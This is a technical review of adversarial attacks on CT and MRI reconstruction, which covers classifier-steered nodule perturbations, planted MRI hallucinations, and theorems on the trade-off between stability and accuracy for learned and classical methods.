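The untargeted attacks above damage the whole image, so a radiologist would probably ask for another scan. A localized attack alters one small region, such as a lung nodule, and leaves the rest nearly intact, so the fault is not obvious. Huang and colleagues earlier removed an artificial lesion from one slice by perturbing the FBP image. Gandikota and colleagues instead perturbed the sinogram, attacking 100 slices that contained nodules marked by radiologists. The predicted malignancy changed for every nodule and every method, including FBP and TV minimisation.

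### Steering the search with a nodule classifier

To change how malignant a nodule looks, the attacker needs a number that measures it. Gandikota and colleagues used a second neural network, a classifier C, which takes a small patch of a CT image and estimates the probability that the nodule in it is malignant. The attack solves this problem:

maximise E(C(P(N(f + δ))), y) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

As before, N is the reconstruction method, f the sinogram and δ the perturbation. P cuts out the patch around the nodule, and y is the classifier's label, benign or malignant, for that patch in the ordinary reconstruction. E is the cross-entropy, here −ln of the probability that the classifier gives to y. E rises from 0.05 to 3.0 as that probability falls from 0.95 to 0.05, so raising E pushes the classifier towards the opposite label. The search again uses projected gradient descent, with up to 50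 steps from each of five random starting points, and each run stops once the label flips.

Gandikota and colleagues used a mask to keep the attack's changes local. A patch of the image appears as a sine-shaped band in the sinogram. They drew a soft-edged blob over the nodule, computed its sinogram and scaled it to a maximum of 1. At every step, they multiplied the perturbation by this mask, which removes any change to rays that miss the nodule. The remaining rays also cross other tissue, but each pixel far from the nodule lies on only a few of them, so the errors there stay small. The soft edge prevents a visible border around the patch.

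Ordinary classifiers are also vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. A change too faint to see can flip the label while the nodule looks the same, and such an attack would reveal nothing about the reconstruction method. In *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020) attacked images of handwritten digits and misled an ordinary classifier after both TV and learned reconstruction, although a person could still read the digits. Gandikota and colleagues therefore used adversarial training, which teaches the classifier to label perturbed examples correctly. They explain that an attack has to change the nodule visibly to flip the label of a classifier trained this way.

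### One hundred nodules, six methods

The table gives PSNR in dB before and after the attack at the 1% bound. The last column shows how well the sinogram computed from each image matches the unperturbed sinogram.

| Method | Nodule patch | Rest of the image | Match with the original sinogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBP | 31.45 → 22.29 | 30.86 → 30.83 | 33.81 → 33.79 |
| TV minimisation | 31.84 → 22.70 | 32.37 → 32.32 | 36.52 → 36.48 |
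| Learned gradient descent | 34.86 → 22.02 | 35.82 → 35.71 | 36.49 → 36.46 |
| FBP-Unet | 35.67 → 19.43 | 36.95 → 36.61 | 36.50 → 36.46 |
| iRadonMap | 34.07 → 18.85 | 35.27 → 35.12 | 36.09 → 36.03 |
| Learned primal-dual | 35.97 → 18.34 | 37.23 → 35.08 | 36.49 → 36.28 |

In the FBP images, the typical pixel error inside the patch rises from 2.7% to 7.7% of the brightness range, while the rest of the image barely changes. The perturbed sinogram has a PSNR of about 55 dB relative to the original, so the typical change per entry is 0.18% of the data range, roughly an eighth of the photon noise. That average includes the entries the mask left unchanged, and rays through the nodule can change by up to 1%.

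The classical methods have a much smaller advantage here than under untargeted attack. Learned gradient descent scores about the same as they do, and the other three networks score 3 to 4 dB lower. Because the search stops when the label flips, these scores mostly reflect how large a change the flip required, and a longer search could do more damage. The 1% attack had already flipped every label, so larger bounds were unnecessary. They also made the attack on learned primal-dual less local, and at the 5% bound the rest of its image fell to 25.72 dB.

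FBP offers no protection because it is linear. An attacker who wants to add a change d to a nodule can compute Ad, the sinogram of d alone, and add it to the measurements. FBP then shows d much as it would show a real difference between two patients. Any method that can depict a real nodule has to respond to such a sinogram, so it will have some sensitivity to localized attacks.

### A classifier as the judge

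Gandikota and colleagues did not ask radiologists to read the altered images. They used the same classifier to guide the search and to test whether it had succeeded, so the perfect success rate mainly measures how well the search worked. Hardening the classifier makes the change visible, but it does not guarantee that a person would see the altered nodule as a cancer or a harmless scar. The success rate also counts a shift in a nodule's predicted probability from 0.45 to 0.55 the same as a shift from 0.05 to 0.95.

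The classifier came from an earlier study by the same group, *Explorable Data Consistent CT Reconstruction* (Dröge, Bahat and colleagues, 2022), which trained it on 244 scans with malignant nodules and 729 with benign ones. The labels averaged the opinions of four radiologists, so "malignant" means that a nodule looked suspicious, whether or not it was biopsied. Gandikota and colleagues attacked single slices, but radiologists scroll through neighbouring slices and compare earlier scans. A convincing deception would therefore need matching changes through a whole stack.

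Like the untargeted attacks, this one requires full knowledge of the method and the patient's sinogram, and the attacker must also know where the nodule is. Gandikota and colleagues did not test whether localized perturbations carry over between methods, as whole-image ones do, so it is unknown whether a nodule perturbation computed for FBP would work on a commercial network.

However, according to Gandikota and colleagues, preliminary experiments by Genzel and colleagues indicated that reconstruction networks largely resist targeted changes. The findings may differ partly because the goals differ. Gandikota and colleagues accepted any change that moved the classifier across its threshold, which is easier than producing one particular feature. Their results on 100 nodules are stronger evidence than a preliminary experiment, but only for this easier goal.

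### Different nodules from one sinogram

The last column of the table shows that the altered images fit the original sinogram almost as well as the ordinary ones. Gandikota and colleagues infer from this that a single scan is consistent with several images that lead to different diagnoses.

Averaging over the whole sinogram makes that fit look better than it is. For TV minimisation, the drop from 36.52 to 36.48 dB means that the total squared mismatch grew by about 1%. Nearly all of that growth should lie in the rays that cross the nodule. If those rays make up a twentieth of the sinogram, or some 25,000 measurements, their squared mismatch grew by about a fifth. Chance alone would be very unlikely to produce such a rise across so many measurements. Software with precise values for the expected noise in each ray could probably detect it, but a score for the whole sinogram would not.

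Dröge and colleagues examined this question directly. They left the sinogram untouched and searched for images that fit it while their nodules received a chosen malignancy score m between 0 and 1. In simplified form, they minimised

‖Au − f‖² / M + λ₁ · H(C(P(u)) − m) + λ₂ · TV(P(u))

M is the number of measurements, so the first term is the average squared mismatch with the sinogram. H grows with the distance between the classifier's score and the target. The last term keeps the patch smooth. They hardened the classifier and averaged its score over rotated and rescaled copies of the patch, to make it harder to fool with an unnatural pattern.

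They ran this search on 100 validation scans, half malignant and half benign, and pushed each nodule towards the opposite extreme. The table shows the average score reached and the average squared mismatch, in units of 10⁻⁵.

| Angles | Malignant nodules, target 0: score | Mismatch | Benign nodules, target 1: score | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.003 | 2.1 | 0.960 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 0.099 | 3.4 | 0.957 | 3.3 |
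| 200 | 0.423 | 30 | 0.922 | 5.8 |
| 360 | 0.526 | 62 | 0.802 | 13 |

With 50 angles, the search could move a nodule to almost any score with little mismatch with the measurements, because far more of the image lies in the null space, the part that does not affect the measurements. With 360 angles, the search did not make the malignant nodules score as benign even on average, and the mismatch was 30 times larger. The extra mismatch was concentrated in the rays that cross the nodule, whereas at 50 angles those rays fitted as well as the others. Checking only those rays therefore works with many angles but not with few.

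In the search, making a suspicious nodule look harmless was harder than making a harmless one look suspicious. Dröge and colleagues do not explain why.

Some images fit the measurements well but looked unrealistic. In one example with 50 angles, the FBP image of a nodule scored 0.2. Target scores within about 0.1 of that gave realistic images in which the nodule still looked markedly different. Target scores of 0.5 or more gave unrealistic images with black areas around the nodule. In another example, a nodule almost disappeared.

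These results limit the inference of Gandikota and colleagues. When a scan has few angles, images with different-looking nodules can fit the same measurements, though a doctor might recognise the most extreme versions as artificial. LoDoPaB-CT sinograms have 1,000 angles, so the range of nodules that fit the measurements comes mostly from photon noise and is probably much smaller than Gandikota and colleagues' whole-sinogram scores imply.

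### Showing doctors several images

Dröge and colleagues propose software that shows doctors the most and the least worrying images that fit the scan. If even the most worrying image looks healthy, this is stronger evidence of health than a single image that a network has pulled towards what is typical. Gandikota and colleagues suggest using their localized attack in a similar way, with the doctor choosing the most plausible result.

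The weak part of the proposal is choosing among the images. If they all fit the measurements equally well, the doctor has to rely on expectations about anatomy, and the network has already used its own prior. The worrying image could also raise too many alarms. With 50 angles, the search raised benign nodules to an average score of 0.96, so nearly every patient would have a worrying image. The proposal can work only if the software is limited to realistic images, and Dröge and colleagues left validation with doctors to future work.

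The best test so far comes from MRI. An MRI scanner records spatial frequencies of the image, and faster scans skip many of them. Morshuis, Schlarmann and colleagues (*Mind the Detail*, 2025) started from one reconstruction of a knee and searched for others that differed as much as possible according to a network trained to detect abnormalities. After each step they restored the recorded frequencies, so every image fitted the scan. Generating each image took about three seconds.

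They then ran a separately trained detector on sets of three images. It found more of the marked abnormalities in these sets than in a single reconstruction or in three images made by rerunning a diffusion model. Its average precision, which falls when a detector raises false alarms, stayed about the same or improved. Rerunning a diffusion model helps less because it usually produces the most likely images, which seldom contain rare abnormalities. As in the CT work, the network that steered the search had to be hardened, since an ordinary one did no better than rerunning the model.

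Morshuis and colleagues used a detector in place of human readers because they found an evaluation with clinicians too difficult at that scale. One version of the method had an advantage because it searched inside boxes placed near the known abnormalities to imitate a doctor's suspicion. The automatic version didn't use these boxes and still found more than the baselines. Morshuis and colleagues suggest that a clinician who sees the images disagree could order further measurements. This seems more useful than choosing between the images because new data can settle the question, but in CT it would mean more radiation.

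### Planting a false line in an MRI scan

In the localized CT attack, the classifier decides what kind of change counts, and the attacker does not choose the exact picture. An MRI experiment from February 2026 gave the attacker that choice. In *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, Buğday, Saeys and Peck drew a short white line in the centre of an ordinary reconstruction and used the result as the target. They then searched for a perturbation δ of the scanner's data that minimises the sum of two averages:

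- inside a small region around the line, the squared difference between the new reconstruction and the target;
- everywhere else, the squared difference between the new reconstruction and the ordinary one.

Buğday and colleagues attacked a pretrained U-Net and a pretrained E2E-VarNet, an unrolled network that uses the recorded data in every round. Their search took 150 steps and could change each recorded value by at most one millionth, in the units of the data. They measured the PSNR between the original and perturbed versions of each scan, both for images made by a plain inverse Fourier transform and for the network's output.

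| Network | Scans | Unprocessed images (dB) | Reconstructions (dB) | SSIM of the reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | knee, one receiver coil | 55.6 | 34.2 | 0.95 |
| U-Net | knee, several coils | 50.4 | 28.5 | 0.82 |
| U-Net | brain, several coils | 61.7 | 26.0 | 0.68 |
| E2E-VarNet | knee, several coils | 50.7 | 31.7 | 0.93 |
| E2E-VarNet | brain, several coils | 60.1 | 41.7 | 0.98 |

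The unprocessed images look almost identical, while the reconstructions differ much more. The scores do not measure how often the line appeared. A thin line covers few pixels and hardly affects the PSNR, so a score of 26 dB means that much more than a line changed. Buğday and colleagues inspected examples themselves and found damage far outside the chosen region. In the images, knee joints changed shape and brains gained folds that did not exist. They judged these distortions plausible enough to mislead an expert, but no radiologist took part.

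They also treat the tiny final value of the minimised sum, around 10⁻⁸ or less, as a sign of success. This is weak evidence, because the bound of one millionth suggests that the image values are also very small. If so, a failed attack could also leave a tiny squared error.

Buğday and colleagues then tried to detect the attack without a clean reference. They reconstructed each scan with TV minimisation and checked whether the result differed more from the network's image when the scan was perturbed. The scores for clean and perturbed scans overlapped almost completely. Two methods always differ slightly in texture across the whole image, and this probably hides a local false detail in a whole-image score.

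The attack method could carry over to CT, because it only requires that the attacker can backpropagate through the reconstruction. The numerical results from MRI cannot be carried over. The MRI networks had to fill in frequencies that the scanner skipped, whereas LoDoPaB-CT provides almost four measurements per pixel. A bound in units of MRI signal also has no counterpart in photon noise. Each MRI measurement describes a pattern across the whole image, so an attacker cannot limit the perturbation to measurements of one spot, as they can in CT by perturbing only the rays through it.

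Comparison with a classical method might work even less well in CT. Buğday and colleagues expected TV minimisation to be free of hallucinations and did not attack it. In Gandikota and colleagues' experiments, localized attacks succeeded every time against both TV minimisation and FBP. If an attacker adds the sinogram of a false nodule to the measurements, the nodule should appear in both the TV image and the network's image, so the two would agree.

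## Why can a small change in the measurements cause a large change in the image?

A scanner records some features of the body so faintly that any method able to recover them must also magnify errors in the data. Training can also make a method more sensitive than accurate reconstruction requires. Mathematicians have proved much more about the first cause than the second.

### Features that the scanner barely records

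Imagine a body with only two pixels, a and b, and a scanner that takes two measurements:

f₁ = a and f₂ = b / 100

If f₂ has no error, software can recover b exactly by multiplying f₂ by 100. But this also multiplies any error by 100. If b is 0.5, f₂ should be 0.005, and an error of 0.01 in f₂ changes the answer from 0.5 to 1.5. The software could instead ignore f₂ and always report b = 0.5. Errors in f₂ would then have no effect on the image, but a tumour that changed only b would never appear. A compromise is to multiply the difference between f₂ and its usual value by 50 and add the result to 0.5. This multiplies errors by 50 and shows half of any real difference in b.

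Every linear scanner model A breaks down into separate channels like these two. Any image can be written as a sum of basic patterns, chosen so that A turns each one into its own sinogram pattern multiplied by a number called its singular value. In the example, the patterns are the two pixels, with singular values of 1 and 0.01. To find how much of a pattern the image contains, software divides the matching part of the sinogram by the singular value, which also divides the noise by that number. Patterns with a singular value of zero make up the null space. They don't affect the sinogram, so they can't be recovered from it.

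A reconstruction problem is ill-posed if some data have no solution, if some have several, or if a tiny change in the data can cause a large change in the solution. A null space leads to several solutions, because adding any of its patterns to one solution gives another. Patterns with very small singular values are nearly as troublesome in practice, because noise hides what the scanner recorded of them.

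With a full set of angles, CT reconstruction is only mildly sensitive to changes in the measurements. Projection followed by back-projection weakens a spatial frequency ω in proportion to 1/|ω|, which the |ω| filter in FBP corrects, so projection alone weakens it only in proportion to 1/√|ω|. A pattern 16 times finer than another therefore reaches the sinogram at a quarter of the relative strength. Taking fewer views makes the problem worse, because more image patterns leave the measurements unchanged. In the apple scans with 50 angles, pixels outnumber measurements by 875,934, so there are at least that many independent patterns of this kind, which make up the null space.

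### The price of telling two similar scans apart

A network can do more than multiply by a fixed number. Suppose b is always 0 or 1 in real bodies. A network could learn to output 0 when f₂ is below 0.005 and 1 when it is above, and would make no errors on clean data. But its output changes by 1 when f₂ changes by only 0.01, so its Lipschitz constant is at least 100.

The same argument works for any method N, any scanner A and any two images u and u′. Suppose N recovers each image from its clean sinogram with an error of at most e:

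1. N(Au) lies within e of u, and N(Au′) lies within e of u′.
2. The distance from u to u′ is therefore at most e + ‖N(Au) − N(Au′)‖ + e, by the triangle inequality.
3. The two outputs must then differ by at least ‖u − u′‖ − 2e.
4. The two inputs differ by ‖Au − Au′‖, and dividing gives the bound.

Lipschitz constant of N ≥ (‖u − u′‖ − 2e) / ‖Au − Au′‖

If two images are a distance of 1 apart, their sinograms differ by 0.01, and the method reconstructs each image to within e = 0.1, its Lipschitz constant is at least 0.8/0.01 = 80. For a less accurate method with e = 0.4, the lower bound is only 20. At e = 0.5 it falls to zero, because the method can return the midpoint of the two images for both sinograms.

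The bound applies only to pairs of images that the method recovers, so prior knowledge can help by ruling out one image of each pair whose measurements barely differ. For example, if b always equals a in real bodies, software can recover b from f₁ and be both accurate and stable. If both images are possible, as with a lung that does or does not contain a faint nodule, no prior removes the conflict between accuracy and stability.

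### Pushing accuracy too far

*The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020) proves theorems based on this argument. "Kernel" is another name for the null space. Most of the theorems hold for any reconstruction method, learned or classical, and they extend to scanners that have no null space but record some patterns very faintly.

Gottschling and colleagues' version of the bound uses a single tolerance η. It assumes that the method recovers u to within η, that the sinograms of u and u′ differ by at most η, and that from the sinogram of u′ the method returns an image within η of u″. The method's Lipschitz constant near Au is then at least (‖u − u″‖ − 2η)/η. If u″ is u′ itself, the method has recovered two images that the scanner hardly distinguishes, a situation they call overperformance. A smaller η means better accuracy but also raises the bound. Training can easily lead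 to overperformance because it favors a small error on every training image, including pairs with nearly identical sinograms.

The theorem also covers a method that recovers u well but returns a poor image u″ for the very similar u′. In that case, the theorem amounts to the observation that a method is unstable if it gives very different images for nearly equal sinograms, which doesn't explain why a network would do so.

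To illustrate the trade-off between accuracy and stability, Gottschling and colleagues trained three copies of the iterative network ItNet on the same images, using simulated MRI data that kept about 17% of the frequencies. They trained one copy without noise, one with a little noise and one with heavy noise. With more training noise, the network was more stable under worst-case perturbations but less accurate.

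Random noise could also produce a harmful perturbation. A continuous method reacts in nearly the same way to perturbations that are close together, so a small ball of harmful perturbations surrounds each harmful one. Noise that can take any value therefore has a nonzero probability of landing in that ball. The theorem does not give the size of this probability, which could be negligible with half a million measurements.

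Gottschling and colleagues obtain a probability close to 1, but only for Gaussian noise centred on a small harmful perturbation, with a spread narrow enough to stay near it. There is no reason to expect photon noise to centre on such a perturbation. Their stronger result, for large numbers of measurements, assumes that the scanner records selected coefficients of a transform such as the Fourier transform, as MRI does. In one of their examples, Gaussian noise with an average of zero made an MRI network remove a feature from the image, so this can happen without an attacker, but one example doesn't show how often it happens.

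### A stable method can invent details

Stability can guarantee false details in an image. Suppose the scanner barely records a detail d, so that ‖Ad‖ is at most a small number δ. Suppose also that a method with a Lipschitz constant of at most L recovers the image u + d to within δ from its noise-free sinogram. If a patient's true image is u and the noise is at most δ, the patient's sinogram differs from that of u + d by at most 2δ, so the method's output differs by at most 2Lδ. The output is therefore within (1 + 2L)δ of u + d. When this bound is small compared with the size of d, the image shows a detail that the patient does not have. With δ = 0.001, L = 10 and a detail of size 1, the false detail is at least 97.9% complete.

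Gottschling and colleagues demonstrated this with a CT network that worked from 50 angles. They trained it on ordinary images and one containing the word "SIAM", which they had designed to leave very little trace in the sinogram. When they gave the network the sinogram of the same image without the word, the word still appeared in the reconstruction. They also trained an MRI network on a brain image with two inserted details, a cartoon mouse in the null space and a thumb that clearly affected the measurements. The network wrongly added the mouse to brain images without it but handled the thumb correctly.

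These demonstrations confirm the mechanism, but Gottschling and colleagues built the details to be nearly invisible and planted them in the training data. How often real lesions meet the same condition depends on the scan. The theorem also states that networks with this fault always exist, but the network in the proof returns the same image whatever the data, and nobody would train such a network.

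Another of their theorems shows that if a method does well on a finite set of images, which can include every training and test image, there are infinitely many larger collections on which it shows false details with high probability. In the proof, they take one image from the set and add many variants of it that contain a nearly invisible detail. The method has learned to return the original, so it gets the variants wrong. Because these collections are built to defeat the method, the theorem does not show that images of real patients' chests form such a collection. It does show that good test scores alone cannot exclude the problem.

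The same theorem also shows that an algorithm given the larger collection can compute networks that reconstruct every image in it without false details, using a different network for each sinogram. But the algorithm in the proof looks up which image matches the data, and no one has a complete list of possible patient images.

Gottschling and colleagues say that these theorems typically do not apply to classical methods based on sparsity, which include relatives of TV minimisation, if the scanner satisfies a technical condition called the robust null space property. Under this condition, two images that are simple in some sense, such as having few abrupt changes, can have nearly identical measurements only if the images are close to each other. The paper does not show that low-dose CT meets the condition.

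### When several patients fit the same scan

In *On the existence of optimal set-valued decoders and their accuracy bounds*, Gottschling, Campodonico and colleagues (2023) define the kernel size as the greatest distance between two possible images that could produce exactly the same data once the noise is taken into account. They proved that no method's worst-case error can be smaller than half the kernel size, and that the best method's worst-case error is at most the full kernel size.

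In the two-pixel example, let b be anything from 0 to 1 and let the noise reach 0.005. A measurement of f₂ = 0.005 could come from b = 0 with an error of +0.005 or from b = 1 with an error of −0.005. The kernel size is then about 1, so any method must be wrong by about 0.5 for some patient. Reporting b = 0.5 limits the error to about that amount. A network that always returns 1, because it trained on a patient with b = 1, is wrong by 1 when b is 0. Gottschling and colleagues proved a similar theorem: for some collections of images, any method that closely fits a training set has a larger worst-case error than the best possible, however good its test scores.

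If b can only be 0 or 1 in real bodies, the safest report, 0.5, looks like nobody. Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, proved what follows when a method must produce realistic images. Consider all the realistic images that fit a given scan to within the noise, and let D be the distance between the two that differ most. A method then shows false details, with errors of at least any size below D/2, if its images are realistic and either of these holds:

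- its output hardly changes under any noise of the permitted size;
- its output always fits the data, and repeated runs on the same scan give nearly the same image.

Two different patients could have produced the same scan, but the method gives only one image, which is wrong for at least one of them. The theorem covers classical, Bayesian and diffusion methods, and the size of the error depends on the scan rather than the software. If a method's images are realistic and fit the data, any false detail is no larger than D, and its sinogram is at most twice as large as the greatest permitted noise.

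Iagaru and colleagues add that jittering does not directly protect against these errors, because it makes a method more stable, and stability is one of the two conditions for them. It can still help indirectly by reducing accuracy.

The theorem does not apply to a method that returns a blurred compromise, because that image is not realistic, or to one that shows the doctor the full range of images that fit the measurements. The second exception supports the proposal of Dröge and colleagues to present several images. The theorem requires noise with a known upper limit, and photon noise has none, although very large errors are rare. It also does not cover the ruined images from untargeted attacks, because they do not look like chests.

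Iagaru and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits shows that noise alone can create the ambiguity. They shrank images of 28 by 28 pixels to 12 by 12 and trained three copies of a network to undo this, leaving the digits 1, 3 and 4 out of training. Without noise, the network restored the first 100 test images almost perfectly, even those of digits left out of training, because no two digits in the collection shrink to exactly the same small image. But the closest small images were only 0.2 to 0.4 apart. With noise of size 0.3, the network turned some digits into others, and with noise of size 0.6 these errors were more frequent and more serious.

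They also ran experiments on MRI and satellite images but not on CT, so the value of D for a low-dose chest scan remains unknown. They estimate D by searching a large collection for images that fit the same scan, but they rarely found any in a public MRI collection. When the search does find some, the estimate is too low if the collection lacks a patient whose image would have fitted.

### What a network misses when it removes noise

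A network learns to remove noise by producing nearly the same image from many noisy scans of the same patient. This insensitivity to noise is called invariance. But a small lesion can change the sinogram by less than the noise does, so a network that is invariant to the noise must be partly invariant to the lesion.

In LoDoPaB-CT, each beam through a patient who attenuates X-rays as much as 20 cm of water has a noise of about 0.11. Suppose the patient has a nodule whose attenuation exceeds that of its surroundings by 5% of water's, or 50 Hounsfield units. If the nodule is 3 mm across, it adds only about 0.002 to each of the roughly 4,200 beams that cross it, and combining them all gives a signal of about 1.4 standard deviations. If half of all patients had such a nodule, an ideal observer who knew exactly where to look and knew the rest of the anatomy perfectly would still be wrong about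 a quarter of the time. For a nodule 7 mm across, the signal is about five standard deviations, and the same observer would be wrong in fewer than 1% of cases.

Training for the lowest average squared error can also reduce the contrast of rare findings. The image with the lowest expected error shows the nodule at its true contrast multiplied by the probability, given the scan, that the nodule is there. Suppose one patient in a hundred has the 3 mm nodule. A typical scan of such a patient raises the probability from 1% to only about 3%, so this image shows the nodule at about 3% of its true contrast. The 7 mm nodule appears at nearly full contrast.

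A network that erased the 3 mm nodule would therefore be doing what it was trained to do, with no error in its design. More photons would help, because they strengthen the evidence in the data. A different training goal could make the network show such nodules more often, but it would then also show them in more patients who have none.

These calculations describe an ideal network. A real network may also be insensitive to differences that the sinogram records clearly, because its training data contained few examples of them. It may at the same time be far too sensitive to other changes in the measurements, because training with noise does not control these two errors separately.

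### Instability that training adds

Training leaves extreme sensitivities in place partly because random noise barely triggers them. A LoDoPaB-CT sinogram has 513,000 entries, so it can change in 513,000 independent directions. Noise spreads over all of them, and its component along any one direction is typically about 1/716 of its total size (716 is the square root of 513,000). An attacker can put the whole perturbation into one direction. A sensitivity that ruins the image under attack may therefore add very little to the training error, so training may do little to remove it.

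Training also has theoretical limits. Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022) proved in *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?* that for some well-conditioned problems, where small singular values do not cause instability, an accurate network exists but no algorithm, even a randomized one, can compute it to a chosen number of correct digits.

A small example shows how a computer can fail to find a good solution that exists. The task is to find the numbers x and y that satisfy px + qy = 1 and make |x| + |y| as small as possible, where p and q are close to 1. The solution is (1/p, 0) if p is larger and (0, 1/q) if q is larger, so when p and q are nearly equal, a tiny change in either can move the solution from near (1, 0) to near (0, 1). A computer that reads p and q to finitely many digits can choose the wrong point, because the next digit may change which number is larger.

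The implications for CT are less clear. Gottschling, Campodonico and colleagues explain that methods of this kind can usually still be computed up to some limit of accuracy, and that the size of this limit decides whether they are useful. A limit in the sixth decimal place would not matter to a radiologist. According to *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (2020), the results mean that no training algorithm works in general, but that under certain conditions one can compute accurate and stable networks for problems such as Fourier imaging from sparse data. Such imaging is closer to MRI than to CT.

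*The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) proves a similar result for classification networks. For many simple problems, training a network whose layers and sizes are fixed in advance makes it either inaccurate or unstable, even though accurate and stable networks exist. CT reconstruction produces an image rather than a class label, so the theorem does not apply to it directly.

Comparisons of trained networks give more direct evidence for CT. If accuracy alone accounted for instability, the more accurate of two networks would always be less stable. In the experiments of Gandikota and colleagues, learned gradient descent was more accurate than iRadonMap both on ordinary scans and under attack, so some of iRadonMap's sensitivity was probably unnecessary. Learned primal-dual was about 1 dB more accurate than learned gradient descent, but its measured Lipschitz bound was almost five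 times as high, which is hard to explain by such a small gain in accuracy. A longer search for perturbations could narrow these gaps.

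## Are learned reconstructors less stable than classical methods?

In the chest CT experiments of Gandikota and colleagues, every network was less stable than FBP and TV minimisation under attacks on the whole image. However, in every problem they studied, including CT, Genzel, Macdonald and März found networks that withstood worst-case perturbations at least as well as TV minimisation (*Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, preprint 2020, journal publication 2022).

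### How to attack TV minimisation

Antun and colleagues had tested a classical method only on perturbations made for networks. Genzel and colleagues considered this unfair and attacked both.

TV minimisation is harder to attack because its image is the result of a search, and no formula gives the effect of each measurement on it. Genzel and colleagues wrote out the rounds of a standard search algorithm as one long chain of calculations, which is an unrolled network with nothing learned, and backpropagated through it. Thousands of rounds would need too much memory and let numerical errors build up, so they started the search close to its answer and backpropagated through only a short final stretch, 20 rounds in the CT case.

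Their attack looks for the disturbance e that solves this problem:

maximise ‖N(Au + e) − u‖₂ subject to ‖e‖₂ ≤ η

Here u is the true image and Au is its noise-free sinogram, so e contains all the noise. The bound η limits the size of e, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Genzel and colleagues state this size as a percentage of the clean sinogram's size.

They also gave TV minimisation an advantage that no hospital could, by trying many values of the weight λ on the test images themselves and choosing a nearly optimal one for every noise level. Mathematicians have also proved that, for images with few abrupt changes and suitable measurements, the error of TV minimisation is at most a constant times η.

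### Ellipses seen from 60 angles

For the CT case, Genzel and colleagues generated 256 by 256 pixel images of overlapping ellipses with mild changes in brightness. They simulated 60 views, which gave 21,780 measurements, or one for every three pixels. A U-Net cleaned up the FBP image, and its training sinograms contained random noise.

Adversarial noise of up to 1% caused almost no visible errors in the network's image, but at 2% false ellipses appeared. The ellipses also appeared when Genzel and colleagues applied FBP alone to the same perturbed sinogram. They concluded that the perturbation had put ellipse-like features into the measurements, so the network had not created these artefacts. TV minimisation failed differently under perturbations designed against it, losing resolution and breaking smooth areas into flat steps.

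This is thin evidence for CT. It comes from one randomly chosen phantom, without averages over a test set, because differentiating through a simulated CT scan took much more computing than the other cases. The searches were also unequal, with 15 steps against TV minimisation and 500 against the network, each from six random starting points. This does not weaken the case for the network, since a longer search could only have found more damage to TV minimisation.

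The full error curves come from other kinds of measurement, mainly simulated MRI. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the magnitude of the true image, for 50 ellipse phantoms and 30 real knee scans. ItNet is the iterative network that later led the LoDoPaB-CT leaderboard.

| Method | Ellipses, no noise | Ellipses, 1% worst-case | Ellipses, 8% worst-case | Ellipses, 8% random | Knees, no noise | Knees, 2.5% worst-case |
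|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TV minimisation | 0.4 | 4.3 | 20.7 | 5.5 | 8.4 | 13.0 |
| U-Net | 2.9 | 5.7 | 20.4 | 3.7 | 8.2 | 9.8 |
| ItNet | 1.5 | 4.2 | 19.0 | 2.5 | 7.1 | 9.2 |

On ellipse images, the methods perform similarly under attack. The U-Net is slightly worse than TV minimisation at every attack level up to 5% and slightly better only at 8%, so on this data the claim that networks are at least as robust depends on ItNet's results. The CT experiment used only the U-Net. On knee images, TV minimisation loses the most accuracy under attack.

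Worst-case noise at 8% does about four times as much damage as random noise to TV minimisation, and five to eight times as much to the two networks. The networks' ratio is larger because they handle random noise better.

These curves are weak evidence about CT because the measurements are different. In the simulated MRI scans, each spatial frequency is measured at full strength or not at all, so every singular value is 1 or 0. A method only has to fill in missing signals, whereas in CT it has to magnify faint ones to recover fine detail.

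Which measurements a scanner takes can affect stability more than how many it takes. When Genzel and colleagues recorded MRI frequencies along parallel lines instead of spokes, both TV minimisation and a network became more vulnerable and showed line-shaped artefacts, even though coverage rose from 17% to 23% of the frequencies.

### Which differences could explain the CT results?

The two CT experiments differ in almost every choice.

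| | Genzel and colleagues | Gandikota and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images | ellipse phantoms | chest slices |
| Measurements | one for every three pixels | almost four per pixel |
| Limit on the perturbation | its total size | the change to each entry |
| Sinogram before the attack | noise-free | contains photon noise |
| TV weight λ | chosen for each noise level | 0.001 throughout |
| Noise in training | random, of varying strength | photon noise at one dose |
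| Networks | U-Net after FBP | four, including a U-Net after FBP |
| Results | individual images | averages over 100 slices |

The two studies express perturbation size on different scales. Gandikota and colleagues measured perturbations as a percentage of the sinogram's range, from its lowest to its highest value. If a typical entry is about half the highest, their 1% is roughly 2% on the scale of Genzel and colleagues, the level at which the false ellipses appeared. The near-invisible errors at 1% on Genzel's scale do not contradict the chest results, because Gandikota and colleagues tried no whole-image attack that small.

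Gandikota and colleagues allowed each of the m entries to change by at most ε, which limits the Euclidean norm of the whole perturbation to ε√m. An attacker limited only by that norm could use all the same perturbations and others, such as a large change to a few beams, so the worst case would be at least as bad for every method. Switching to this limit could close the gap only by degrading FBP and TV minimisation more than the networks.

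**Tuning of TV minimisation.** Choosing a new weight for each perturbation size should help TV minimisation, yet it did better against the networks in the experiment that used one fixed weight. That weight was probably not the best even for ordinary scans, since TV minimisation scored 31.62 dB there and 33.36 dB in the comparison by Leuschner and colleagues, while FBP scored about the same in both. Better tuning would probably have widened the gap on chest CT.

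The test images were flat ellipses with clean edges, which suit the prior in TV minimisation almost perfectly. This should again have favoured TV minimisation in the experiment where it did worse. But the ellipses were also easy for the network, because they came from the same random generator as its 25,000 training images.

A recent CT study without attacks shows how much the match between training and test images matters. *Learned Regularization for Sparse-View CT* (Abo Oraig, 2026) tested a plug-and-play method, which alternates between correcting an image towards the measurements and cleaning it with a network trained to remove noise. On pictures of clothing, the method scored 3.1 dB below TV minimisation when its network was trained on handwritten digits, and 2.2 dB above it when the network was trained on clothing. These numbers are a rough guide at most, because Abo Oraig used one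 small network and chose the CT analyses after seeing results.

Genzel and colleagues did move from phantoms to real anatomy in MRI, and the networks kept their advantage. Neither team ran its CT attack on the other's images.

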